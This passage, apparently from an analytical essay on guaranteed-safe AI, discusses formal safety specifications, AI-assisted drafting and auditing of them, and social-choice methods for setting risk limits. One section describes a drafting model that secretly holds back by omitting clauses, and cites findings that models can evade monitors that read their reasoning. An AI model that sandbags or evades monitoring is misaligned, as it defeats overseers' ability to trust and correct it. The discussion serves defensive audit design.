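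|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full balancing | 5,000 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Partial balancing | 1,000 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Reserves only | 200 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the risk threshold is $10^{-4}$, or 100 in a million, all four plans pass. If stakeholders tighten it to $10^{-6}$, only doing nothing passes, because its counted risk is always zero.

Suppose that a blackout harms somebody on one freezing evening in 100 if the controller does nothing, and that full balancing would reduce this to one in 1,000. The stricter limit makes harm ten times as likely. It also blocks the reserves-only plan, which may be safe, because the modellers can't show that the error per command is below $4.5\times10^{-9}$. Showing that would take more than twice as much evidence. Full balancing would fail to meet the limit even with a perfect model.

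Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion in their model. If the robot might destroy a large amount of something people value for a tiny gain on its objective, the policy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately.

Over long periods, even the looser limit might permit nothing. D'Alessandro describes an argument by the philosophers Mogensen and MacAskill that ordinary actions slightly change when people conceive children, and so change who exists. If a person exists only because the controller acted, and later breaks a leg, the harm formula treats that person as harmed in the trajectory with the controller and unharmed in the one without it. A controller that changes when a city's lights go out could therefore violate the limit within a generation. The specifiers could count only people who are already alive, but then a system that poisoned the next generation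 would pass.

A safety specification tolerates errors better than a specification of values, as long as the system can do something harmless when it isn't allowed to do its job. A power grid controller has no harmless option on a freezing evening, so the people writing its specification have to worry about forbidding too much as well as allowing too much.

### One task instead of the whole world

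A specialised system can often use a definition of safety that fits its setting, as successful specifications for kernels and other software show. For automated medical research, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how dangerous the molecules may be to human health.

But a narrow task makes a specification of values shorter too. People mostly want a chess program to play legal moves and win, and a few requirements about accuracy, size and speed cover most of what they want from a compression library. The specification is shorter because the task is narrow, and much of that reduction would occur whether people wrote down prohibitions or goals.

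Supporters can accept this and recommend using AI only for narrow tasks. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how much useful work these tasks include. Dalrymple estimates that tasks with a single correct answer produce 5–12% of GDP, which suggests that narrow tasks include a lot of useful work, but far from all of it.

A narrow task can also have wide effects. The specification for a controller that runs a diesel generator beside a school has to cover the harm that exhaust could do to the children's lungs. The claim that a safety specification is narrower than a specification of values is still best supported when "narrower" refers to scope, because engineers have written and used specifications for narrow systems.

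### The eight worked examples

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight uses of guaranteed-safe AI, each with a specification. If safety specifications were mainly lists of prohibitions, these eight should be too.

| Example | What it forbids | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Code translation | Certain kinds of security flaw | A program equivalent to the original |
| Autonomous driving | Breaches of safety rules | Functional driving in set scenarios |
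| Household robots | Harm to people | Cleaning, tidying, fetching, and adapting to each person's needs |
| Medical diagnosis | Nothing explicit | Precise diagnoses and effective treatment advice |
| Data-centre management | Security breaches and illegal computing | Efficient allocation under business agreements |
| Rewriting old software | Bugs and vulnerabilities | The software's intended function |
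| DNA screening | Synthesis of dangerous sequences | Synthesis of sequences that help people flourish |
| Climate stabilisation | Nothing explicit | A stable climate and healthy ecosystems |

None of the eight only forbids outcomes. Two only state goals, and six do both.

The count depends partly on wording. "Keep the climate stable" could become "never let the climate become unstable", which sounds like a prohibition. A better test is whether a system that did nothing would meet the specification, and in all eight cases it would not. A translator that produced no code would fail, as would a robot that never moved or a DNA synthesiser that refused every order. An inactive climate agent would fail because greenhouse gases are already changing the climate.

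The examples differ in how much judgement about values they need. Code translation, software rewriting and data-centre management mostly rely on decisions already made in an existing program, contract or law. Driving can partly rely on traffic law. The other four need an account of health, harm, flourishing or a healthy ecosystem, and some of these are about as broad as anything in a value specification. For instance, somebody would have to decide whether a gene therapy that makes children taller helps them flourish.

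These are short illustrations that use "safety" in a broad sense, so the count doesn't prove that a pure list of prohibitions is impossible. But it suggests that supporters find it hard to say what a useful system should avoid without also saying what it should achieve.

### Where values return

One response is to move the goals from the safety specification to a separate task objective. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis plans for formal specifications of both task success and safety.

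Suppose two controllers both keep the hospital's risk within its limit. During a shortage, one cuts off whichever homes are cheapest to disconnect, mostly in remote villages. The other rotates the cuts between districts. Both satisfy the safety specification, so the choice between them depends on the task objective, and the first does better if the objective is to minimise cost. The specifiers could require equal treatment in the safety specification, but that would add another value to it. If they leave it out, somebody still has to write it into the objective or accept that the controller may treat districts unequally.

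Separating the safety specification from the objective is still useful, because a good safety specification limits the damage that a bad objective can do. But a short safety specification leaves more to specify in the objective, so comparing only the safety specification with a full account of values leaves out the work of specifying the objective.

Stakeholders also need values to weigh a system's benefits against its risks before deploying it. Suppose a controller saves £1 million a year and has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 5,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 a year, so the benefits exceed the risks only if a life is worth less than £2 million. A value specification would include how much a life is worth in money, but a safety specification that gives only the probability of an accident doesn't. However, people make such decisions without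 a complete theory of value, and they only have to decide about one system at a time.

The choice of what to leave out of the world model is harder to see. A modeller who omits air quality gives no weight to the children's lung health, perhaps without noticing. Dalrymple warns that even a fully transparent model has free parameters, and that in areas such as crime these can encode bias in ways that are hard to notice. A reviewer who reads only the specification may miss a judgement built into the world model.

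Ammann's 2026 thesis describes specifications as reflecting choices about acceptable risk and about trade-offs between competing preferences. Ammann hopes for specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Such a specification would go far beyond a minimal list that everyone already accepts, but it would still be narrower than a full specification of values, because the public would only have to endorse the rules for a particular system.

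### The reply that every approach needs a specification

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the difficulty isn't special to their proposals, because most approaches to AI safety need a formal safety specification, or at least a formal statement of what developers should optimise the system for. Marklund and colleagues' theorem supports this answer, since it covers objectives learned from human ratings as well as hand-written ones.

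An objective learned from human ratings also leaves things out, so the difficulty of specifying values is not by itself a reason to reject guaranteed-safe AI in favor of training a model on ratings. Critics can at least read a written specification and point to what it omits.

Even if every approach needs a specification, the objection that a good enough one may be out of reach still stands, because every approach may fail for the same reason. Guaranteed-safe AI also needs a more complete specification than most approaches do. Developers who train a system on ratings and then test it don't promise that the risk of harm is below one in 10,000. Making that promise requires a definition of harm with very few gaps, because otherwise the figure will give people too much confidence.

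The approaches also differ in how long a mistake can last. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system might keep learning what people want while it operates, so that no fixed objective has to be right from the start. In guaranteed-safe AI, people can also change the specification when they find a fault, but the old proof may not cover the revised specification. Until somebody finds a new proof, the operators have to run the system without a guarantee or switch to a backup.

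## How specifications are drafted and checked

New proofs are taking less time to produce because AI systems now write them on a scale that no human team could match. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used Anthropic's AI system Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library. A person reading one line a second would need about 50 eight-hour days to read the proofs for one library, but nobody has to read them because a program checks every step.

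A security rule such as "never write outside the memory allotted to you" applies to almost any library, so it can be reused across many of them. Rules about what a particular library is meant to do have to be written separately for each one.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people have stopped asking how to prove something about a program and now ask what they can prove. Keles is optimistic about formal verification, but has little confidence in a system just because somebody has verified it, since verified systems can still have bugs.

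### What a checker can't confirm

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the stated theorem. It can't confirm that the statement means what its author intended. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 that bears on the distribution of prime numbers, shows how the two can come apart. The hypothesis concerns a function of complex numbers that starts out as a sum:

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

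The sum converges only if the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, but the function has a standard extension to other inputs. According to the hypothesis, the real part of $s$ is 1/2 wherever the extended function equals zero, except at the inputs −2, −4, −6 and so on. If an author forgot the extension and stated the hypothesis only for inputs where the sum converges, the statement would be trivially true because the function is never zero there, and Lean would accept a short proof of it.

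Mathematicians would notice this mistake quickly, because the correct statement takes a few lines and they have known it for over 160 years. Less familiar statements take more work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a theorem by Peter Scholze in Lean. Expert mathematicians spent a month translating just the statement of its key intermediate theorem.

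There is no accepted version to compare a draft safety specification with. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and argues that only the user can finally settle whether a specification is correct. This probably also explains why AI has improved faster at proving than at specifying. A developer can train a model on millions of attempted proofs because a checker marks each one automatically, but marking an attempted specification takes a person, or a substitute that may be wrong.

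### Dividing the work between experts, models and auditors

Few people know both what a power grid needs and how to write it in temporal logic. Guaranteed-safe proposals therefore have domain experts state requirements in their own words. AI models then translate these into formal language and suggest alternatives, and humans audit the results.

Ammann's 2026 thesis lists the tools this would require. Authoring tools would let people move back and forth between an informal request and a formula or diagram. Elicitation tools would help them express requirements that they have never put into words or that each of them knows only in part. Auditing tools would show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ammann also wants a version control system that analyzes the formal content. For example, the hospital might ask for power within a minute of a line failure, while the network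 operator asks for five minutes to inspect the line first. The system should identify which requirement a proposed change would break, whereas ordinary version control would only show which lines of text differ.

A short example shows what such an audit might involve. Suppose the hospital's engineer asks that "after any power cut, the supply must be back within a minute". An AI model translates this as

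$$\text{A:}\quad \forall t:\;\neg\text{Power}(t)\;\Rightarrow\;\exists t'\in(t,\,t+60]:\;\text{Power}(t').$$

Under Rule A, if the power is off at time $t$, it must be on at some moment in the following 60 seconds. This closely resembles the request, and a busy reviewer could easily approve it. But a controller that supplies power for only one second in every minute also satisfies the rule, and it leaves the hospital without power for 98% of the day. Rule A requires the power to come back but doesn't require it to stay on. In a shortage, a controller trained hard to cut costs might well exploit this gap.

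An audit tool could find the problem by asking the model for a second reading and searching for trajectories on which the two disagree. A second reading might require the power to return within a minute and then stay on for an hour:

$$\text{B:}\quad \forall t:\;\neg\text{Power}(t)\;\Rightarrow\;\exists t'\in(t,\,t+60]:\;\forall s\in[t',\,t'+3600]:\;\text{Power}(s).$$

| Trajectory | Rule A | Rule B |
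|---|---|---|
| One 30-second cut, then power all day | Passes | Passes |
| Power for one second in every minute | Passes | Fails |
| Two 30-second cuts, 40 minutes apart | Passes | Fails |

The search only has to show the engineer the trajectories in the last two rows, not determine which rule is right. The engineer will reject the flickering supply, which eliminates rule A. The two short power cuts are harder to judge. If the hospital's batteries can easily cover both, rule B is too strict, and somebody has to write a third version.

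The method fails if both drafts leave out the same thing. For example, Rules A and B both treat power as either on or off. If the voltage drops so low that the ventilators stop, the predicate "Power" may still be true, and no trajectory in the model will show the drop in voltage.

Asking for more drafts helps only if their mistakes are independent. If each draft had a 30% chance of omitting a necessary clause, and the omissions were independent, ten drafts would all omit it about six times in a million. But drafts from one model share training and start from the same sentence. If the wording of one request in ten leads every draft to omit the clause, no number of drafts can bring the failure rate below 10%.

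### Scoring a specification before anything is built

Lahiri describes a way to measure the quality of a formal rule using examples of correct behaviour. The rule is "sound" if it accepts every correct example. (This differs from the sense in which a bound on risk is sound.) It is "complete" to the extent that it rejects examples deliberately made wrong. For a safety specification, low completeness is the dangerous fault, because the rule permits things it should forbid. A conservative predicate is designed to avoid this by rejecting some correct behaviour as well, which makes it less sound in Lahiri's sense.

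One of Lahiri's examples is a rule that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The rule requires every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". We can score it on the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], for which the right answer is [2, 3], by trying four wrong answers:

| Wrong answer | GPT-4's rule | Corrected rule |
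|---|---|---|
| [2, 3, 5] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |

GPT-4's rule scores 50%. It excludes wrong elements from the result but doesn't require the right ones, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The corrected rule also requires the result to include every element that appears in both lists. An automated test revealed the omission. In the full evaluation, such tests also revealed three specifications that the experts had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copy-and-paste errors.

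This evidence is discouraging about human audit alone but more encouraging about audit with good tools. Experts approved a two-line rule about lists that allowed a program to do nothing, which is the same kind of fault as a safety rule that lets the power flicker. The score depends on which wrong answers the testers try. If they had only added elements and never removed any, GPT-4's rule would have scored 100%. Testers can try thousands of small changes for a program that handles lists, but for a general-purpose AI system they would first have to imagine the harmful trajectories, and they would probably miss some that the specifiers also missed.

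### How often the drafts are right

Lahiri and colleagues' TiCoder system provides the best evidence that asking users questions can help. A programmer describes a function in ordinary language, and a model writes several candidate programs. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs and asks the programmer about those. For instance, it might ask whether the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] are [2, 2]. If the programmer answers no, TiCoder discards the candidates that keep repeated elements.

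In a controlled study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. They also found the work less mentally demanding with TiCoder. The improvement is large enough to take seriously despite the small sample. But the tasks were short benchmark problems, where a developer can quickly tell whether an answer is right. An engineer looking at a day of grid readings may not know whether anyone would be harmed.

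Other experiments tested the rules that language models write without consulting anyone. On a collection of hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects, rules that models wrote from ordinary descriptions caught one bug in eight, including some missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers rules from program runs. GPT-4's rules were much sounder and more complete than GPT-3.5's, so today's models would presumably do better still. For a guarantee, however, the bugs that the rules miss matter more than the ones they catch.

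*BODHI* (2026) reports a more recent benchmark based on Hyperkernel, an experimental operating system. In each of its 245 tasks, a model is given the code for one kernel operation and has to write a matching formal specification. The best of twelve models got 55% of the tasks right on its first attempt. Better models have come out since, and people can also give a model more help than the benchmark did, such as *BODHI*'s guide to translating 15 kinds of code pattern.

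Another project, *Specula* (2026), uses AI agents to write formal specifications of system software and then automatically searches them for faults. It concludes that a reliable method can be built from unreliable agents. This is plausible and good news for software, but Specula and the kernel benchmark both start from existing code, which developers can run and compare with the specification. The hospital's engineer has no existing program to compare with. Even when a program exists, a specification may faithfully describe its bugs, so somebody still has to decide which behaviour they want.

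Written standards are the next best source for a specification. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI agents turned the published standards for 20 network data formats into formal specifications. The agents used automatically generated test cases to correct their drafts, and other tools then compiled the specifications into provably correct code for reading data in those formats. Power companies also have detailed technical standards, so AI models could probably draft part of a grid specification the same way, but there is no comparable standard for when advice harms somebody.

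The broadest review, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), has less encouraging findings. It covers 38 studies, published between 2022 and 2026, on formally verifying the plans of AI agents based on language models. When models translate ordinary language into formal logic, the formulas are usually well-formed but often don't mean what the original sentence meant. Rule A from the hospital example has this flaw. Verification based on such a translation can give false assurance.

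The review also describes a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers. Blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to the agents completing tasks safely. A specification made up of rules for single actions, such as "don't issue a refund without checking the order", can be correct in every rule and still fall short of what its writers wanted overall.

None of these studies measures how often AI models correctly formalise a broad requirement such as "don't harm residents". The results for code help identify which parts of formalisation are hard, but they are a poor basis for estimating the error rate for such requirements.

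### Making the text short enough to audit

The length of a specification matters as much as the quality of the tools used to check it. Suppose a long specification has ten faulty clauses and an auditor has an 84% chance of catching each one, which was the success rate of TiCoder's users. If the chances are independent, the auditor will catch all ten about 17% of the time. A second audit that missed faults independently of the first would raise this to about 77%. But a clause that looks right to one expert will often look right to another, so the real improvement would be smaller.

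Reducing the number of clauses may work better. Lahiri points out that one well-chosen rule about a whole program module can replace hundreds of rules about its separate functions. For the grid, a rule that the power going in must always equal the power used, stored and lost could replace many rules about particular lines and batteries. Reviewers can think hard about one rule, and an engineer is more likely to have an opinion about it.

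Reviewers also have to repeat part of their work whenever a specification changes. *BODHI* cites a revision of the seL4 microkernel that affected less than 5% of the code but required about a person-year of changes to the specification and proofs. AI should greatly reduce the work of updating proofs, but if people then revise specifications more often, total auditing could increase.

Some developers will prefer to specify only what they can define well. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formally verifying security properties ninth in importance. It says verification can't remove every risk, but argues that securing just the parts people can define formally would leave an AI agent far fewer ways to exploit a system. This is a sensible use of imperfect specifications because they don't have to cover everything to be useful.

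### If the drafting model is unreliable

Besides making honest mistakes, the drafting model might deliberately do worse work than it could, without telling anyone. It might do this if it objected to the project, or if training had given it a goal that a strict specification would hinder.

In a guaranteed-safe project, a model that holds back can do much more damage when drafting a specification than when searching for a proof. If it holds back during the proof search, no certificate appears and the developers lose time. But a specification it drafts may look finished while lacking a necessary clause, and the project would seem to be going well because it is easier to prove that a system meets a weaker specification.

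A single project would be unlikely to reveal that a model was holding back when it drafted a specification. Suppose the model drafts 90% of clauses correctly when it tries and 80% when it holds back. Evaluators would need to check about 200 independent clauses from each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

Reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers is a worthwhile way to look for bad faith, but an audit shouldn't depend on it. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra found that models of this class could evade monitors that read such reasoning, although mostly in tests that instructed them to. The overview also found that Astra was less likely than another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

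Ammann's thesis assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up formal work "without needing to be blindly trusted". ARIA makes a similar claim in its call for security projects, which *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes with approval: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The paper introduces Keystone, a project funded by the call, which aims to build verified software for running language models for many customers at once. Part of the project is keeping customers isolated from one another when the same processor handles their queries.

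ARIA's claim is correct for the proofs in such a project, because a checker tests them, but for the specification it depends on how good the audit is. The rule "No customer's query may affect another customer's answer" is short enough for anyone to read. The specifiers still have to decide whether it covers the time an answer takes, since a burst of queries from one customer could slow down everybody else. If an AI model settles that question in the definition of "answer" without flagging it, an auditor who reads only the main rule will miss it.

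Human auditors have a much better chance against some errors than others:

| Error in the draft | Grid example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong number or unit | 60 minutes instead of 60 seconds | Reading the clause |
| Contradictory assumptions | A line that carries both over 100 and under 90 megawatts | An automatic search for contradictions |
| A missing clause about something in the model | Power that flickers | A counterexample |
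| A misleading definition | "Power" that is true at any voltage | Reading the definition, or testing it on real records |
| Something missing from the model | Diesel fumes | An outsider who thinks of it |

Contradictory assumptions are especially dangerous because anything can be proved from a contradiction. If the world model contains one, a prover can find proofs that the grid is safe and that it isn't, and the checker will accept both. Developers can test for this by running the prover on an absurd statement, such as 1 = 0. If it finds a proof, the assumptions are inconsistent, but they may be inconsistent even if it doesn't.

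Most of these remedies also rely on software that an AI model may have written or operated. A model that left a clause out of the draft could choose harmless edge cases to show the auditors. Developers can reduce this risk by using another company's model, or an ordinary search program that people have checked, to look for counterexamples. Ammann accepts that how much people can benefit from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

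Developers could also test the audit by having someone remove, for example, 50 clauses from a copy of the specification before the auditors begin. If the auditors notice that 42 are missing, they have caught 84% of the planted omissions. A low score would be a good reason to distrust the approved text, but a high score is less informative because the test only covers clauses that somebody had already thought to include.

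## Who decides what risk is acceptable

Somebody has to decide whether a one in a million chance of a hospital losing power is low enough, because no proof or audit can establish that. The people who bear the risk may want a different limit from the people who pay to reduce it. Dalrymple and colleagues define the specification as encoding "societal risk criteria". They say these should "ideally" be determined by collective deliberation, so their definition recommends deliberation but does not require it.

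### The sociotechnical gate

In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple planned a sociotechnical process that would follow a finished proof and precede deployment. Stakeholders would deliberate about the specification, bargain over whatever they couldn't agree on, and decide whether to deploy each system. Heitzig (2024) notes in *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI* that the thesis's method includes social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

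Dalrymple's October 2024 call for proposals offered a total of £3.4 million to between two and six teams, for up to 18 months from March 2025. The money was for research on how representative groups could deliberate about specifications and risk thresholds, and which bargaining methods could handle differences that nobody can reconcile. The sum is less than 6% of the programme's budget, which seems low given how much depends on the answers. ARIA set aside another £1 million for later work on how the systems affect society.

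Ammann keeps the aim in her 2026 thesis, under the heading of sociotechnical integration. She also asks whether institutions can absorb the technology without people losing the means to keep those institutions in line with their interests.

However, the gate has a smaller role than Dalrymple intended. Some of the decision procedures were meant for the bylaws of a non-profit organisation that ARIA later decided not to fund. The programme's new applications are mostly in computer security, where the rules seldom require anyone to accept a stated risk of injury.

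ARIA chose six projects:

| Project | Led by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems | Markus Brill, University of Warwick | Combining people's views on safety |
| Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure | Aviv Ovadya, AI & Democracy Foundation | Deliberating about specifications |
| Law-following AI | Cullen O'Keefe, Institute for Law & AI | AI systems that obey the law |
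| Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society | Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, Meaning Alignment Institute | Describing society mathematically |
| AI-enabled Governance Models | Alex Petropoulos, Centre for Future Generations | Decisions inside AI developers |
| Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification | Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe, University of Birmingham, and Yang Zhang, CISPA | Checking safety without exposing private data |

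Brill's and Ovadya's projects are the most directly relevant to who sets a risk limit. O'Keefe's subject may offer a shortcut, because legislatures have already decided what conduct is acceptable in many areas. The most relevant published results are mathematical and come from social choice researchers.

### One limit from three opinions

Suppose three groups have to agree on a yearly limit for the probability that a grid controller causes a harmful blackout. Patients who use ventilators at home want one in a million. Other households, who would pay for extra reserve power, want one in 10,000. The network operator wants one in 1,000. The limit depends heavily on the rule for combining their views:

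| Rule | Resulting limit |
|---|---|
| Average of the three numbers | 1 in 2,700 |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average of the exponents | 1 in 21,500 |
| Bargaining (Nash) | 1 in 100,000 |
| Veto (the strictest request wins) | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The veto gives a limit about 370 times stricter than the ordinary average, although nobody's opinion has changed.

The ordinary average mostly reflects the operator's request, because the other two numbers are much smaller. If the patients asked for zero risk, the average would hardly change. If the operator asked for one in 100, it would rise to about one in 300. Averaging the exponents (−6, −4 and −3) treats each factor of ten equally, but it lets the patients lower the limit by exaggerating. With the median, no group can pull the limit closer to what it wants by overstating its view.

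The veto protects everyone from risks they reject. But each additional group can only make the limit stricter, and if the limit is strict enough, the only controller that passes may be one that does nothing.

Bargaining requires more information. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option that maximises the product of everyone's gains, compared with what they would get if the talks failed. Suppose the groups score their gains from each limit like this:

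| Limit | Patients | Households | Operator | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 168 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 210 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rule picks a risk of one in 100,000, which was nobody's first choice. Multiplying the groups' scores has the advantage that nobody has to compare one group's points with another's. If the patients doubled all their scores, every product would double and the choice would stay the same.

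The weakness is that the result depends on how much each side would lose if talks failed. Suppose the operator already has a good conventional controller, so that it would lose 4 points less without an agreement. Its gains fall to 6, 3, 1 and −4, the products for the two middle limits become 72 and 42, and the limit loosens to one in 10,000. The patients now face ten times the risk because the operator needs the agreement less, which is a poor reason to expose them to danger even if it may describe bargaining realistically.

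### When people vote on clauses

A specification usually has many clauses, and voting on each one separately can produce a specification that no system can satisfy. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* that naive ways of combining judgements can lead to cyclical preferences or logically inconsistent conclusions.

Suppose a grid can provide any two of the following during a shortage, but not all three: uninterrupted power for the hospital, uninterrupted power for remote villages, and a cap on bills. One group wants both power guarantees but no cap. Another wants the hospital guarantee and the cap, and a third wants the village guarantee and the cap. A controller could satisfy any one of these groups. But if the groups vote on each requirement separately, all three requirements pass by two to one, and the search for a proof will fail because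 no controller can meet them all. Stakeholders therefore have to vote on whole specifications, or at least learn which combinations are feasible before they vote.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy et al., 2026) studies how to decide which options society should consent to. Each person scores the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. A rule then returns every option that society consents to, which may be all of them or none. The paper gives three reasons for excluding an option: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

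Their basic rule for protecting minorities lets a group $S$, out of $n$ people, block an option $c$ if everyone in the group finds $c$ unacceptable and

$$\frac{\text{number of options that everyone in } S \text{ prefers to } c}{\text{number of options}} \;>\; 1-\frac{|S|}{n}.$$

Suppose there are ten possible rules for rationing power, and 30% of the population live in remote villages. The other 70% accept a rule that always cuts off the villages first, so it would pass a simple majority vote. Under the formula, the villagers can block that rule if they all prefer more than seven of the ten options to it, which means they can block their two worst options. This gives them blocking power roughly in proportion to their numbers. Earlier work by the economist Hervé Moulin showed that no formula can guarantee every group more than this without sometimes rejecting every option.

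This seems fairer than a majority vote or a veto for everyone, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the list of options. If the operator adds ten absurd rationing rules that the villagers like even less than the one that cuts them off first, that rule is no longer near the bottom of their ranking, and they can't block it. Dong and colleagues also propose a version in which a minority can more easily block an option that few people accept. They tested their rules on five datasets from elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral dilemmas. On every dataset, the rules that could violate a principle in theory did violate it in practice.

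### Looking for something everyone accepts

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), which ARIA supported, keeps the veto but expands the options to include mixtures of deployments. A mixture could, for example, send 90% of the traffic to a high-performance model and 10% to a more robust one. Stakeholders see a proposed deployment and answer only yes or no.

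In one example, each of three options falls below somebody's minimum standard, but a mixture that uses them 25%, 60% and 15% of the time meets all three standards. If no mixture can satisfy everyone, the algorithm proves it. The designers then know that more negotiation won't help and that they have to find a safer option.

Mixtures work only if people judge them by their average. A patient looking at yearly figures may accept a controller that is dangerous one night in four, but still object on a dangerous night. Choo and colleagues also assume that stakeholders answer honestly, although someone who wants a stricter system could gain by rejecting proposals they find acceptable.

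Another obstacle is the number of questions, which in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders for any method that is always right. That is manageable for a dozen organisations, but a country would have to choose representatives.

### The candidates for the job

Before anyone can combine views, somebody has to decide whose views count. The main candidates differ in what they know and whom they answer to:

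| Author | Special knowledge | Answers to | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | The system's abilities and faults | Owners and customers | Companies' own AI safety levels |
| Operators and domain experts | How the grid or hospital works | Employers and professional bodies | Engineering standards |
| Regulators | Accidents across a whole industry | Ministers, Parliament and the courts | Limits on industrial risk |
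| Elected bodies | Competing public priorities | Voters | Health and safety law |
| Citizens' assemblies | Everyday experience of those affected | Whoever convened them | Ireland's assembly on abortion |
| International bodies | Risks that cross borders | Member states | Aviation standards |

Developers currently make many of these decisions by default. They know their systems best, but they also profit from loose limits on risk. The American proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) objects to companies deciding for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It would have government agencies set hazard levels, as the US Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities.

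Developers who write their own specifications may not bear the consequences of a mistake. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises large developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The committee of MPs and peers wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm. A developer that wrote its own specification could define harm narrowly, prove that the system avoids it, and leave a hospital using the system to deal with any other harm.

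Operators know more about what can go wrong locally, but a network operator also pays for the reserve power that a strict limit requires. Citizens' assemblies don't have this conflict of interest. Their members are usually chosen by lot and have time to question experts. Ireland held its 2018 referendum on abortion after an assembly had recommended changing the law. But voters can't remove an assembly that makes a bad decision, and the assembly disbands long before any accident the system might cause.

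An international agreement would suit risks that no border can stop. ARIA now thinks a timely one on gatekeepers is unlikely.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the first collective decision should be whether to use AI for a task at all. People who would reject the system outright can't do so if they are consulted only about its acceptable failure rate. The paper also points out that some groups may deserve more weight than others at a given stage, and proposes that a democratic body set those weights, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers. This is sensible, but someone would still have to choose the council's members.

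ARIA would be a poor choice to set the limits itself. Its independence from ministers is useful for research, but it also leaves voters with little control over its decisions. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, questioned ARIA's independence from the AI industry. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she wrote that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to stay on as chair. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked the government what safeguards it had put in place.

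### How Britain set its limits for industry

ARIA originally wanted to give AI quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In Britain, the published risk limits for nuclear power followed a 1983–85 public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor, where objectors could cross-examine witnesses from the electricity board that wanted to build it. The inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The HSE did so in 1988, invited comments, and revised the document in 1992. In 2001 it extended the approach to other industries.

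The HSE treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker. The limit is one in 10,000 for a member of the public, who hasn't chosen the risk. It regards a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

The harm formula has no equivalent of that middle band. Suppose a grid controller exposes each of 10,000 residents to a yearly risk of death of one in 50,000, so one resident dies every five years on average. A second sensor would halve the risk for £100,000 a year, or £1 million per life saved. Under the HSE's approach, the operator would have to install it unless £1 million is grossly disproportionate to the benefit of saving a life. A specification that only caps each resident's yearly risk at one in 10,000 would not require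 the sensor, because the controller already meets the cap. Specifiers could add such a duty, but they would then have to decide how much money a reduction in risk is worth, which is the sort of value judgement that a minimal specification was meant to avoid.

The HSE's public limit is the same number as the one in Dalrymple's formula, but it applies to the risk to one person, while the formula limits the probability that the system harms anybody at all. If a million people each had a one in 10,000 chance of dying each year, about 100 would die every year. Limits for individuals are therefore too lax for a system that affects a whole country, so the HSE also has a limit for large accidents. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if such an accident is expected more than once in 5,000 years.

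A societal risk curve extends this idea to accidents of every size and allows deadlier accidents less often. The method goes back to Reginald Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, who proposed a curve for reactors in 1967. Farmer plotted releases of radioactive iodine rather than deaths. In his call, Dalrymple asked for ways to find out what curves a society would accept for high-stakes AI.

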